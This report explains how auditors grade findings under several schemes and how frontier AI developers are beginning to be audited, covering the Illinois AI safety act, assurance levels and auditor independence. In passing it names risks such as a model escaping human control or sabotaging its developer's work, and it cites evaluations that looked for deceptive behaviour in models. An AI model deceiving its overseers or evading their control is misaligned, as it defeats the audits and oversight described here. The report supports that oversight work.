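Gomez and colleagues include an invented risk register for a frontier AI developer that ranks risks by likelihood and impact. Theft of the model's weights by a state and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons each score 15. A dangerous-capability test that misses something important scores 10, and internal misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. Three of the five risks, including the weapons risk, have no date of last assessment. In a real register, an auditor would want to know the basis for the weapons score.

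Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a very unlikely catastrophe (1 × 5). A company whose worst case is many deaths should therefore have a separate rule that no finding with the highest impact can rank as low.

### Assurance levels and priorities in the UK

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO, keeps two judgements apart. It rates each area of an audit, such as governance or human review, by how much assurance the evidence gives:

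- High assurance: limited scope for improvement, and no significant further action expected.
- Reasonable assurance: some scope for improvement.
- Limited assurance: considerable scope for improvement.
- Very limited assurance: a substantial risk that the organisation will not comply, and a need for immediate action.

The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, a template for its audits of AI, gives each recommendation one of four priorities. "Urgent" recommendations address clear and immediate risks to the organisation's ability to comply with data protection law. "High" ones address risks that the organisation should tackle at the earliest opportunity. "Medium" ones can take longer, or concern controls that already offer some protection. "Low" ones improve existing controls or ask the organisation to finish what it has already planned.

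The separation is useful because an area with reasonable assurance can still contain one urgent problem. But the template defines "urgent" by the organisation's ability to comply, not by harm to people. It also warns that the organisation's own priorities may differ, and against comparing the report with other ICO reports. The supermarket therefore couldn't use two such reports to choose between suppliers.

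### Three opinions on online platforms

For the yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines, the European Commission requires auditors to reach one of three conclusions on each legal obligation. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion. "Negative" means it did not comply.

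One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations negative. A platform that fails one obligation out of eighty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails forty, so a reader has to look at the individual conclusions.

How a finding is ranked depends largely on what the rules call the materiality threshold, the shortfall that the auditor decided beforehand to tolerate. Errors can exceed this threshold individually or combined. The report must also document any obligation that the platform broke for only part of the year.

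### A number for medical devices

MDSAP calculates a grade from four questions about each finding. The first concerns the clause of ISO 13485 that the company breached.

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Does the clause affect the device's safety and performance indirectly or directly? | 1 if indirectly, 3 if directly |
| Is this a repeat of an earlier finding under the same sub-clause? | Add 1 |
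| Did the company both lack a required procedure and fail to do what the procedure should have covered? | Add 1 |
| Did a faulty device reach the market as a result? | Add 1 |

The sum can reach 6, but MDSAP records a 6 as a 5. GHTF saw no benefit in telling the two apart, because a 5 already calls for some intervention. For example, if a company fails to control a supplier (3), an earlier audit found a problem under the same sub-clause (+1), and a faulty product has shipped (+1), the grade is 5.

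Clauses 4.1 to 6.3, on matters such as documents, management and training, count as indirect, except the one on the file describing the device, which counts as direct. Clauses 6.4 to 8.5, on matters such as design, production, complaints and reports to authorities, count as direct, except the one on internal audits, which counts as indirect.

The third question has changed since 2012. GHTF added a point whenever a required procedure was missing from the company's documents. MDSAP adds the point only if the company also failed to carry out the activity properly, because people sometimes work well without a written procedure and sometimes ignore the one they have. The exception for internal audits, which are supposed to find the other problems, is also new. Under the 2012 rules, a company with no written procedure for internal audits would have received a 4 at the first finding. Under the 2021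 rules, it receives a 1, or a 2 if it also failed to carry out the audits as required.

The time limit for counting a finding as a repeat is less clear. GHTF's version covers the two previous audits of the same sub-clause. MDSAP's version refers to audits within the previous three years but keeps GHTF's explanation about two audits. In both versions, the fault need not be the same. For example, a poorly validated coating process at one audit and a poorly validated moulding process at a later one count as a repeat.

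In *MDSAP in 2026*, a guide for manufacturers, Chen (2026) describes the scheme as still in use, with the changed third question. Chen also reports that the February 2026 revision of the audit method added checks on AI devices that update themselves. Auditors now verify that these updates stay within the limits of a plan regulators approved in advance. Some AI systems are therefore already subject to numerical grading.

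MDSAP's *Post-Audit Activities and Timeline Policy* (2022) requires the auditing organisation to inform regulators within five working days of the end of the audit if it found at least one grade 5 finding or more than two grade 4 findings, perceives a threat to public health, or detects fraud or counterfeit products. The full report is then due within 45 days instead of the usual 90.

MDSAP gives no grade for the audit as a whole. Each regulator decides for itself what to do about the individual grades.

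### Three findings under five schemes

Suppose auditors visit three companies that make AI software for reading chest X-rays. The first has no incident response plan, meaning no written procedures for complaints, reports to regulators or warnings to users. The second has a plan that calls for a yearly exercise but has never held one. The third had to send regulators forty incident reports this year and sent one three days late. Each company is receiving this kind of finding for the first time, and no faulty software has reached a hospital.

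No auditor would apply all five schemes to one company. The grades below come from applying each scheme's wording as if it covered these cases. For likelihood and impact, scores up to 5 are low, scores from 6 to 14 are medium, and scores above 14 are high.

| Scheme | No response plan | Plan never exercised | One late report in forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Major | Minor | Minor |
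| Likelihood × impact | 3 × 5 = 15, high | 3 × 4 = 12, medium | 2 × 2 = 4, low |
| ICO priority | Urgent or high | Medium or low | Low |
| Platform audits | Negative | Positive with comments | Depends on the threshold |
| MDSAP | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every scheme ranks the missing plan highest or joint highest, but they disagree about the other two findings. MDSAP gives the late report the same grade as the missing plan because both fall under clauses with a direct effect on safety. It gives the exercise finding a 1 because ISO 13485 doesn't require an exercise, so the company broke only its own rule. In a similar MDSAP example, a manufacturer skips a yearly check that only its own procedure required, and the grade is 1 if the process hadn't changed and safety was not at issue.

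An auditor could also argue for grading the late report as a 1, since MDSAP assigns findings with no effect on safety or performance to the indirect clauses. The grade can therefore differ by two points depending on how the auditor judges a three-day delay.

In a platform audit, an auditor who had decided beforehand to allow up to 5% of reports to be late would accept one late report in forty (2.5%). With no such allowance, that one late report would make the conclusion negative, which would make the overall opinion negative too.

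The incident response plan that has never been exercised seems to deserve a higher rank than the one late report out of forty. Thirty-nine reports on time are decent evidence of a working process, whereas nobody knows whether the other company's plan works. This ranking holds only if forty is the total for the year. If the auditor drew the forty at random from several hundred reports and found one late, the share of late reports could be as high as 9.4% at 90% confidence, which would deserve a higher grade than a single late report.

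The likelihood scores are the least reliable numbers in the table. If the auditor rated the likelihood of an incident 2 instead of 3, the missing plan would score 10 and drop to "medium".

### Is "Medium" right for deleted incident logs?

In one sample finding, rated "Medium", a normal retention schedule erased conversations before anyone could investigate them. According to Gomez and colleagues, this weakens the analysis of causes and makes repeat incidents more likely. The finding's owner is in information security, and a management response is due in the first quarter, subject to legal review.

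A "Medium" rating could be justified because the company detected the incident and other records, such as account details and access logs, may have survived. The rating would fit the ICO's definition of medium priority, which covers controls that exist but need improvement.

The case for "High" looks stronger. The loss has already happened, so there is no need to estimate its likelihood. It also weakens several controls at once, because investigators, engineers and anyone reporting to an authority all need the same conversations. The developer in this example also faces risks such as catastrophic cyberattacks, where failing to learn from one attempt could have very serious consequences. A certification auditor could reasonably doubt that the company had effective control of its investigations, which would make the finding major.

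A "Medium" rating is fair if the deletion affected one minor incident out of fifty, but not if it would have erased the evidence of any incident that took longer than usual to investigate. The sample doesn't show which is true. The auditor could find out by checking what evidence remained of each of the past year's five most serious incidents on the day its investigation began.

The sample also cites no criterion. The developer could correctly reply that it followed its retention policy. The auditor needs to cite a requirement that the deletion violated, such as a promise in the incident response plan to preserve evidence.

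The remedy has a gap as well. Keeping flagged sessions for 90 days does nothing for sessions that nobody flagged.

### What a grade sets in motion

After receiving the findings, the company normally has to make a correction, which repairs the single case, and take corrective action, which removes the cause. Root-cause analysis, the search for why the problem arose, comes between the two. "The recruiter forgot" is rarely a sufficient explanation. The auditor asks whether removing the proposed cause would have prevented the finding. If the supermarket emailed the plan to store managers in January and left them to tell the recruiters, other stores are likely to have the same problem.

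A higher severity grade mostly changes how much proof the company must give and how soon. MDSAP's report to the regulators includes the manufacturer's plan for every open finding, but it includes evidence that the manufacturer has begun to carry out the plan only for findings graded 4 or 5. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, if the certification body does not verify the remedy for a major nonconformity within six months, it must repeat stage 2 of the audit before it can recommend a first certificate.

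The ICO asks the organisation to accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation. According to the ICO's guide to AI audits, the organisation then completes an action plan that states how and when it will carry out what it accepted, and who will do the work. The ICO reviews progress about six months after the audit. In 2022–23 the ICO made more than 1,500 recommendations, and organisations accepted over 99% of them. Accepting a recommendation takes little effort, so the acceptance rate doesn't measure how many recommendations organisations carried out.

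Under the ICO's *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, what happens after a compulsory audit depends on both the severity of the breaches and the organisation's attitude. If the breaches are few or minor, the manual provides for an ordinary follow-up. For serious breaches, the ICO can offer monitored voluntary compliance, but only if the organisation accepts all the recommendations and shows that it is willing to act on them. If the organisation fundamentally disagrees and the ICO remains confident in its findings, the ICO can turn to enforcement.

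Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification bodies must suspend a company's certification when its management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements. In most cases a suspension should last no longer than six months. If the company doesn't resolve the problem in the time allowed, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. A narrower scope is easy to miss, since the software company could keep its certificate and lose only the part that covers the hiring tool. The supermarket should therefore reread the scope every year.

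### Proof of closure

An auditor closes a finding after accepting that the company has dealt with it. Companies often ask for this as soon as they have rewritten the procedure. The rewrite shows that the procedure is better designed, but the auditor also needs evidence that people follow it.

Under the ICO's monitored arrangement, the organisation sends evidence for each recommendation at agreed intervals. Auditors either confirm that the action is complete or explain why the evidence falls short. For the supermarket, the evidence could look like this:

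| Finding | What the supermarket may offer | What would justify closure |
|---|---|---|
| Late register entry | A new training slide | A run of later entries made on time, checked against emails and complaints |
| No recorded decision on suspending the tool | A new field in the register | Completed decisions for later incidents, dated before the deadline |
| Plan never exercised | A date for next year's exercise | The exercise record, and proof that staff carried out the agreed actions |

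The number of later entries needed follows from the sampling formula. Suppose a tenth of register entries used to be late. To be 90% confident that the rate is now below a tenth, the auditor needs n entries in a row without a late one, where

0.9^n ≤ 0.10, which gives n = 22.

At forty entries a year, 22 entries take about six and a half months to accumulate. An auditor who closes the finding after a month has seen only three or four, and those would probably have been clean even if nothing had improved. For rare events, such as decisions to suspend the tool, the wait would be far too long, so an exercise provides better evidence.

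### Many small findings with one cause

An auditor might find that the register has no field for decisions, alerts go to an unread mailbox, two monthly reports are missing and one entry was late. Each finding is minor, but they all go back to March, when the previous head of recruitment left and nobody took over the work. The list omits the serious finding, which is that nobody is in charge of the process.

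The schemes differ in how far they account for minor findings that add up to a larger problem. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows several minor nonconformities to become a major one. The threshold in platform audits applies to errors both individually and in combination. MDSAP auditors combine several instances of one breach into a single finding, unless the instances concern different aspects of a clause. They grade each finding separately, so three findings that are graded 1 and appear unrelated keep that grade even if they share a cause.

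Likelihood-and-impact scores are perhaps the worst affected, because managers usually sort findings by score and start at the top. An auditor should therefore write the cause next to each finding and sort by cause before grading. If five findings share a cause, the auditor should add a separate finding for that cause, with a grade that reflects all five effects.

Merging findings can also hide the scale of a problem. "The register is incomplete" could describe two missing entries or forty, so the merged finding has to state how many are missing.

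### Would two auditors give the same grade?

GHTF designed its scheme because regulators and auditing organisations could differ on how significant a nonconformity was. It included nine worked examples but reported no test of whether auditors who used the scheme agreed more often.

The schemes can grade the same finding differently. In *MDSAP Audit Findings*, a discussion among quality managers on the Elsmar forum, one participant describes an auditor who asked for three records of document changes and found only one. The finding was a first occurrence with an indirect effect, so it got MDSAP's lowest grade, but the auditor also classed it as major under the ISO scheme. Another participant thought this reasonable, because two failures in three suggest that the whole process is at fault. One anecdote can't show how common such cases are, but the conflict follows from the rules, since MDSAP's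 points don't depend on how many records in a sample fail. According to MDSAP's *Guidelines on the Nonconformity Grading and Exchange Form* (2021), auditors record both grades for each finding, so regulators can at least see the difference.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how consistently auditors grade findings about AI governance. It would not be hard to make one. Two auditors could grade the same fifty written findings without talking to each other. The share on which they agree is misleading by itself, because some agreement happens by chance. The ICO's ratings for 2022–23 show how much. It gave 12 ratings of high assurance, 33 of reasonable, 12 of limited and 2 of very limited. Two auditors who handed out ratings at random in these proportions would agree with probability

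(12/59)² + (33/59)² + (12/59)² + (2/59)² ≈ 0.40.

A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two auditors agreed on 70% of the findings, kappa would be (0.70 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Review by colleagues can reduce differences in grading. In the ICO's compulsory audits, managers check the draft report, and the manual recommends that auditors who took part in the visit read it first if it contains narrative findings. The medical device regulators also check the auditing organisations, and their forum, the IMDRF, has a method for grading the nonconformities they find there (IMDRF, 2021). An organisation that habitually grades too leniently can therefore receive findings itself.

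### Pressure to lower a grade

The pressure to understate findings is strongest when they would otherwise just cross a threshold. A third grade 4 finding brings in the medical device regulators, so the manufacturer gains a great deal if the auditor merges two findings or moves one to an indirect clause. If a nonconformity is graded minor, a company can obtain its certificate with a plan to fix the problem instead of proof that it has been fixed. The certification body may also prefer to grade a finding as minor, since the company pays it and could hire a different one next time.

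Under MDSAP, a company cannot get a finding's grade lowered by fixing the problem. The grade describes what the auditor found, and only a documented appeal can change it. The ICO's manual allows changes to a draft report only where evidence supports them, and has auditors explain each refusal to the organisation. Internal auditors would do well to copy both rules and keep the draft grades. The board should ask for an explanation if a third of the "high" findings in the draft become "medium" in the final report without new evidence.

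A softer label can have a similar effect. In the published report of its platform audit, Google (2024) labels management's own view of each obligation either "In compliance (positive)" or "Partial compliance (negative – except for)". The Commission's rules have no category for partial compliance. The second label hides nothing, since it includes the word "negative", but a hurried reader will remember "partial compliance".

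### No agreed scale for AI

AI auditors could borrow MDSAP's scoring method, but its split between direct and indirect clauses works because regulators agreed on which parts of ISO 13485 bear on a device's safety. Nobody has made such a list for ISO/IEC 42001 or Article 17 of the AI Act. It would also be harder to make, because a log may be a formality in one AI system and the only means of discovering discrimination in another. Laws also add their own terms, such as "substantial compliance" in Illinois's law for frontier developers.

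The criterion "a faulty device was released" also has to be adapted for AI systems. A hiring tool, for example, is already in use when its maker changes it, and a new version can reach every customer within an hour. The closest equivalent would be "people received decisions from a faulty version", with the number affected stated next to the grade.

Until a common scale exists, an auditor can make the grades easier to check by publishing their definitions before the audit and giving a one-sentence reason for each grade. The reason for grading the supermarket's missing decision could be "High, because nobody with the power to stop the tool considered doing so while it was ranking applicants wrongly." The head of recruitment can dispute that sentence more easily than a bare "High".

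## Audits of frontier AI developers

The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models are beginning to face the same kind of review as the makers of hiring tools and medical devices. Reviewers usually judge a company mainly against its own safety framework, which sets out how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published such a framework by May 2025. Outsiders can read these frameworks but can rarely tell whether the companies follow them.

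### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It is the first US state AI law to require independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The bill had passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The maker of the hiring tool would be exempt unless it trained a model on that scale.

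From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. From the same date, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each company must hire an independent auditor every year.

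The audit covers one section of the Act, which requires the framework and the reports that accompany new models, and bans misleading statements. The deadlines for reporting incidents to the state are in another section, so the audit doesn't directly cover them. The auditor can still examine incident response, because the framework has to describe it and the company has to follow the framework.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. It must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

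The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry them out
- the method, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

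The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". If a developer promised four threat reviews a year and held three, one auditor could report a deviation and another could leave it out. Auditors should state in the report how large a shortfall they treated as material. The assessment of internal controls is probably the most useful part of the audit, because the auditor must find out whether the person named in the framework could actually stop a release.

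Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. Officials can request access to the report, though the same redactions apply. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to hold some.

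A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring the case. The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit, so the first public reports may arrive well after January 2028.

### California, New York and the EU code

California and New York also impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither state requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws are otherwise similar, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models across the country. The Illinois reports will appear on the companies' websites, where customers in California can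 also read them.

At the signing, Pritzker complained that Congress had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, Capitol News Illinois reported. If the federal government does adopt rules, a company could comply with those instead, provided Illinois has designated them as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules would have to include independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

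Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories must make someone responsible for assurance that their management of systemic risk is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues explain that the company decides whether its own staff or outsiders do the work. This assurance is broader than what Illinois requires, since it covers adequacy as well as compliance, but the public may never see the results.

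### Turning promises into tests

Many of a framework's promises are vague, which makes it harder to audit than the supermarket's two-day rule. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess a framework.

The cheapest way to audit a developer's promises is to grade each one as written. For example, a company might promise to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's capabilities. A pass or fail grade on that promise is easy for readers to understand, but the company might pass by emailing a single sympathetic professor.

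The second is to translate each promise into controls. In a hypothetical example, a company wants the safety case for its model to stay accurate after release. It appoints two people to monitor the safety case, gives the on-call engineer an escalation procedure, sorts user feedback, reviews threats every quarter and holds a meeting after each release. An auditor can ask for four dated threat reviews and compare the meetings with the list of releases. However, none of the five controls requires anyone to correct the safety case, so the company could carry out all of them and still keep one that everyone knows is wrong. The auditor therefore has to check the design of the controls before checking whether they were carried out.

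The third way is to grade the maturity of each process from 1 to 5. If a company has promised to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level 1 means it does little forecasting, while level 3 means it forecasts consistently and management uses the results. Level 3 is often the target. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels even though only one marks compliance. Controls look like the best choice for most companies. They take work to write, but they leave dated records.

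### Who could review, and what they would publish

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm. These are the authors' own judgements, and three of their five criteria show the difficulty:

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
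| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm scores high on all three, so the paper suggests combinations, such as an accounting firm that subcontracts an evaluation firm. Law firms can also offer attorney-client privilege, which may keep the findings confidential. Confidentiality appeals to a company worried about the findings but is unhelpful if the review is meant to reassure the public.

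Reviewers of a safety framework can use the same four kinds of information that Gomez and colleagues apply to incident response. These are structural (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (such as approval emails), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (such as model test results).

After the review, the company can disclose nothing, announce that the review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with its planned follow-up. It can also give governments or large customers more than it gives the public.

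In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm reads structural documents at a time the company chooses, and the company announces only that the review happened. Homewood and colleagues consider this a feasible first step. It would provide almost no evidence of compliance, because organisation charts can't show whether anyone followed the framework. In their "comprehensive" version, the auditor uses all four kinds of information every year, and the company delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas. Illinois requires a yearly audit and a published report, but it doesn't require a company to delay anything because of a bad result.

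### Internal audit at three levels

Gomez and colleagues propose that a company's internal audit team report directly to the board and work at three levels. An internal team is at the company all year, whereas an outside auditor visits for a few weeks or months.

Model-level audits check whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect how the model behaves and whether filters block harmful answers. They examine the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards.

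At the system level, the team examines what surrounds the model, including access controls, monitoring, protection of the weights and incident response. Experienced IT auditors can do much of this work, and the findings stay valid for longer than findings about the model itself. But system-level findings can't establish how dangerous the model is, or therefore how strong the controls need to be.

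At the governance level, the team checks who approves a release, what the board is told and whether the company keeps its published commitments. Of the three levels, this one costs the least to audit and its findings stay current the longest. The findings can also mislead, because a company may not follow its written procedures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures on paper before its 2017 data breach but left known software flaws unpatched.

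One recommended arrangement is a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists. Employees can then keep the most sensitive material to themselves, while the specialists make the work more credible. A young company could start with an outside provider, as the British bank Monzo did in 2018 before moving most of the work in-house by 2024.

Only a third party may perform the Illinois audit, so an internal audit can't replace it. An internal audit can find problems beforehand, which is why Homewood and colleagues recommend an internal review first. The outside auditor should then ask for all of the year's internal findings, including those the company has closed, because a problem fixed the week before the visit may have lasted eleven months.

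### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same developer can differ greatly in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit could have found. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the upper levels depend on early investment.

| Level | Length | Access the auditor needs | What the audit can detect | Cost | Feasible from |
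|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, with and without filters; some internal documents and key staff | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff from several departments | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked from a larger set | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
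| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data, processes and decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

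Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The Illinois Act does not specify a level, but it seems to require something closer to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, and it is hard to see how they could write a "detailed assessment" of internal controls on that basis.

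An AAL-2 audit would cost about 1 million dollars, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold. The maximum penalty for a first failure to undergo the audit is also 1 million dollars, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to comply. The higher penalty for later violations and the embarrassment of a lawsuit probably matter more.

Even a thorough audit can suffer from what Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", in which auditors test the public model and miss a riskier version that staff use internally. To find such versions, the auditor needs an independent source, as with incident registers, and can use records of how the company used its computing power. At the lower levels, the auditor usually has to take those records on trust.

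### What companies had done by the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier auditing in their sense did not yet exist in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and most of their work concerned models rather than the organisations behind them. The main documented steps were:

- Anthropic: a certificate for ISO 27001, the information security standard; a commitment to commission reviews of compliance with its safety framework; and a review by METR of its report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work.
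- OpenAI: a commitment to outside audits of its security controls; a METR review of how it tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b; and access for Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, to the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.
- G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi: a commitment to commission compliance reviews of its framework.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers addressed.

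METR's review of the sabotage report comes closest to an audit, and Brundage and colleagues count it among the first at AAL-1. Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and a completed checklist of assumptions, and METR judged where the evidence was strong or limited. METR relied mainly on those answers rather than inspecting the most sensitive evidence itself. The review therefore seriously tests Anthropic's argument but provides weaker evidence that its staff do what the answers describe.

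METR's review for OpenAI had a narrower purpose, which was to assess whether OpenAI had a sound method for determining if someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b to a dangerous level. METR worked from documents and recommended changes, but did not test the model. Apollo saw more sensitive material, under limits on time and volume, but it was looking for deceptive behaviour in the models and did not examine OpenAI's governance.

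An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company protects information, so it does not show that the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any outside assurance extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

Outside review can help before the reviewer has read anything, as when Anthropic came across its missing transcripts while preparing material for METR.

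### An easy framework is easy to pass

Illinois prescribes the topics a developer's framework must cover but sets hardly any standards, so developers can write criteria they are sure to meet. For example, a developer could set its danger threshold so high that no model reaches it, and a compliance auditor would have nothing to report.

Companies can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to word them vaguely. Homewood and colleagues quote a clause from Anthropic's framework under which the company "may" consult outside experts, and suggest replacing such clauses with conditions that require the company to act. They also suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to test.

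The frameworks are public, so researchers and competitors can judge whether a framework is good enough, while the auditor judges whether the company follows it. Under the Illinois Act, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare a company's practice with regulations and industry best practice, though they concede that existing regulations contain few substantive standards.

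A company with a weak framework can still do well in an audit that reports only on compliance. Publicity helps critics notice the weakness, but nobody has to fix it. A finding of "substantially complied" indicates how reliably the company followed its framework, and readers would need to consult the framework itself to learn what it required.

### Few auditors, and their clients pay them

Few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and many who know the models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They also propose accrediting auditors and recruiting from universities, where many researchers have the technical skills.

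The auditor's dependence on fees is harder to remove. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm with five equally large frontier clients and no other work would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the usual limits may be too strict for such a small industry and call for urgent research into payment models that don't rely on the audited company.

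The Illinois ban on financial interests and on fees tied to results is useful, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The Act also does not set up an accreditation scheme. Illinois will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. It could pay auditors from a similar fund and assign them to developers itself, which would remove much of the pressure to please the client.

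### Access without leaks

Auditors who can inspect a company's security could also compromise it. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without any of its safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count includes many third parties other than auditors, so it is a weak guide to the risk from an audit.

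Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders check their security under controls that an AI developer could copy, such as vetting the reviewers, logging every file they open and having them work on site. Brundage and colleagues also describe software that lets a developer and a reviewer run a test without seeing each other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

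Illinois lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying. Excessive restrictions would damage the audit, because an auditor without notes can't show how they reached a finding, and no one else can check it. It would be better to keep the auditor's working papers on the developer's premises, in a system the developer's staff can't alter. Security concerns justify careful handling of model weights and security details, but they are a poor reason to withhold board minutes or release approvals.

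### Three releases between audits

Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that rate, about three major releases would occur between yearly audits. Smaller changes, such as giving a model access to a new tool, can happen at any time.

Gomez et al. and Brundage et al. both propose matching the timing of audits to what the auditor examines. Yearly audits suit governance, which changes slowly. Gomez et al. suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for sudden problems, and continuous automated checks of logs and access controls. Brundage et al. want auditors to state the model version and settings on which each conclusion rests, and want the conclusion to lapse when these change materially.

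The Illinois Act requires only a yearly audit. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model, so the auditor can check what the company did before each major release that year. The auditor has only about three releases to examine and so does not need to sample them.

An audit after release works as a deterrent, but it can't stop a bad release. If a company skips a test in March and the auditor discovers it the following January, people will have used the model for ten months. Preventing that would take a review before release, which Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist because it could delay the launch.

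## What audits have found, and whether better documents mean safer systems

Few audits of AI systems in use are public. Most of the public ones come from government auditors and data protection regulators, and they examine how an organisation governs its AI. None of the audits below measured whether people came to less harm afterwards. The evidence on whether audits reduce harm comes mainly from factories, hospitals and oil and gas plants, where researchers have studied audits for decades.

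### An incident system with no box for AI

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former service members, lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), inspectors searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and they found no mention of AI in it.

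This doesn't show that the tools did no harm. The form had no category for AI, so someone reporting a wrong dose would pick a category that described what happened to the patient. They also might not know that a chat tool had drafted the notes. VA had no way to mark records written with AI, so the inspectors couldn't check a sample of them for errors. In 2025 VA's patient safety centre asked the military health agency that shares the system to add AI to the list of causes, but never got a formal decision.

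The inspectors found some evidence of how staff used the tools in an app for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. Staff chose what to upload, so the app is only a rough guide to everyday use.

VA's leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and left responsibility with the user. They had classed another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as "high-impact" under White House rules. The scribe listens to appointments and drafts notes, and because of its classification it got testing before release, monitoring and extra human oversight. Most of the shared clinical prompts were for similar work but had none of these safeguards. People could disagree about whether a drafted note is "a principal basis" for a medical decision, which is part of the White House definition. But the inconsistency is the inspectors' best finding, because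 VA can hardly apply that definition to the scribe and not to a chat tool doing the same job.

To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cited a study that found a 1.5% rate of invented content in AI-written clinical notes. In 44% of those cases, the error could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, an overall rate of about 7 in 1,000. The study did not test VA's tools, and the inspectors did not report any injured patients.

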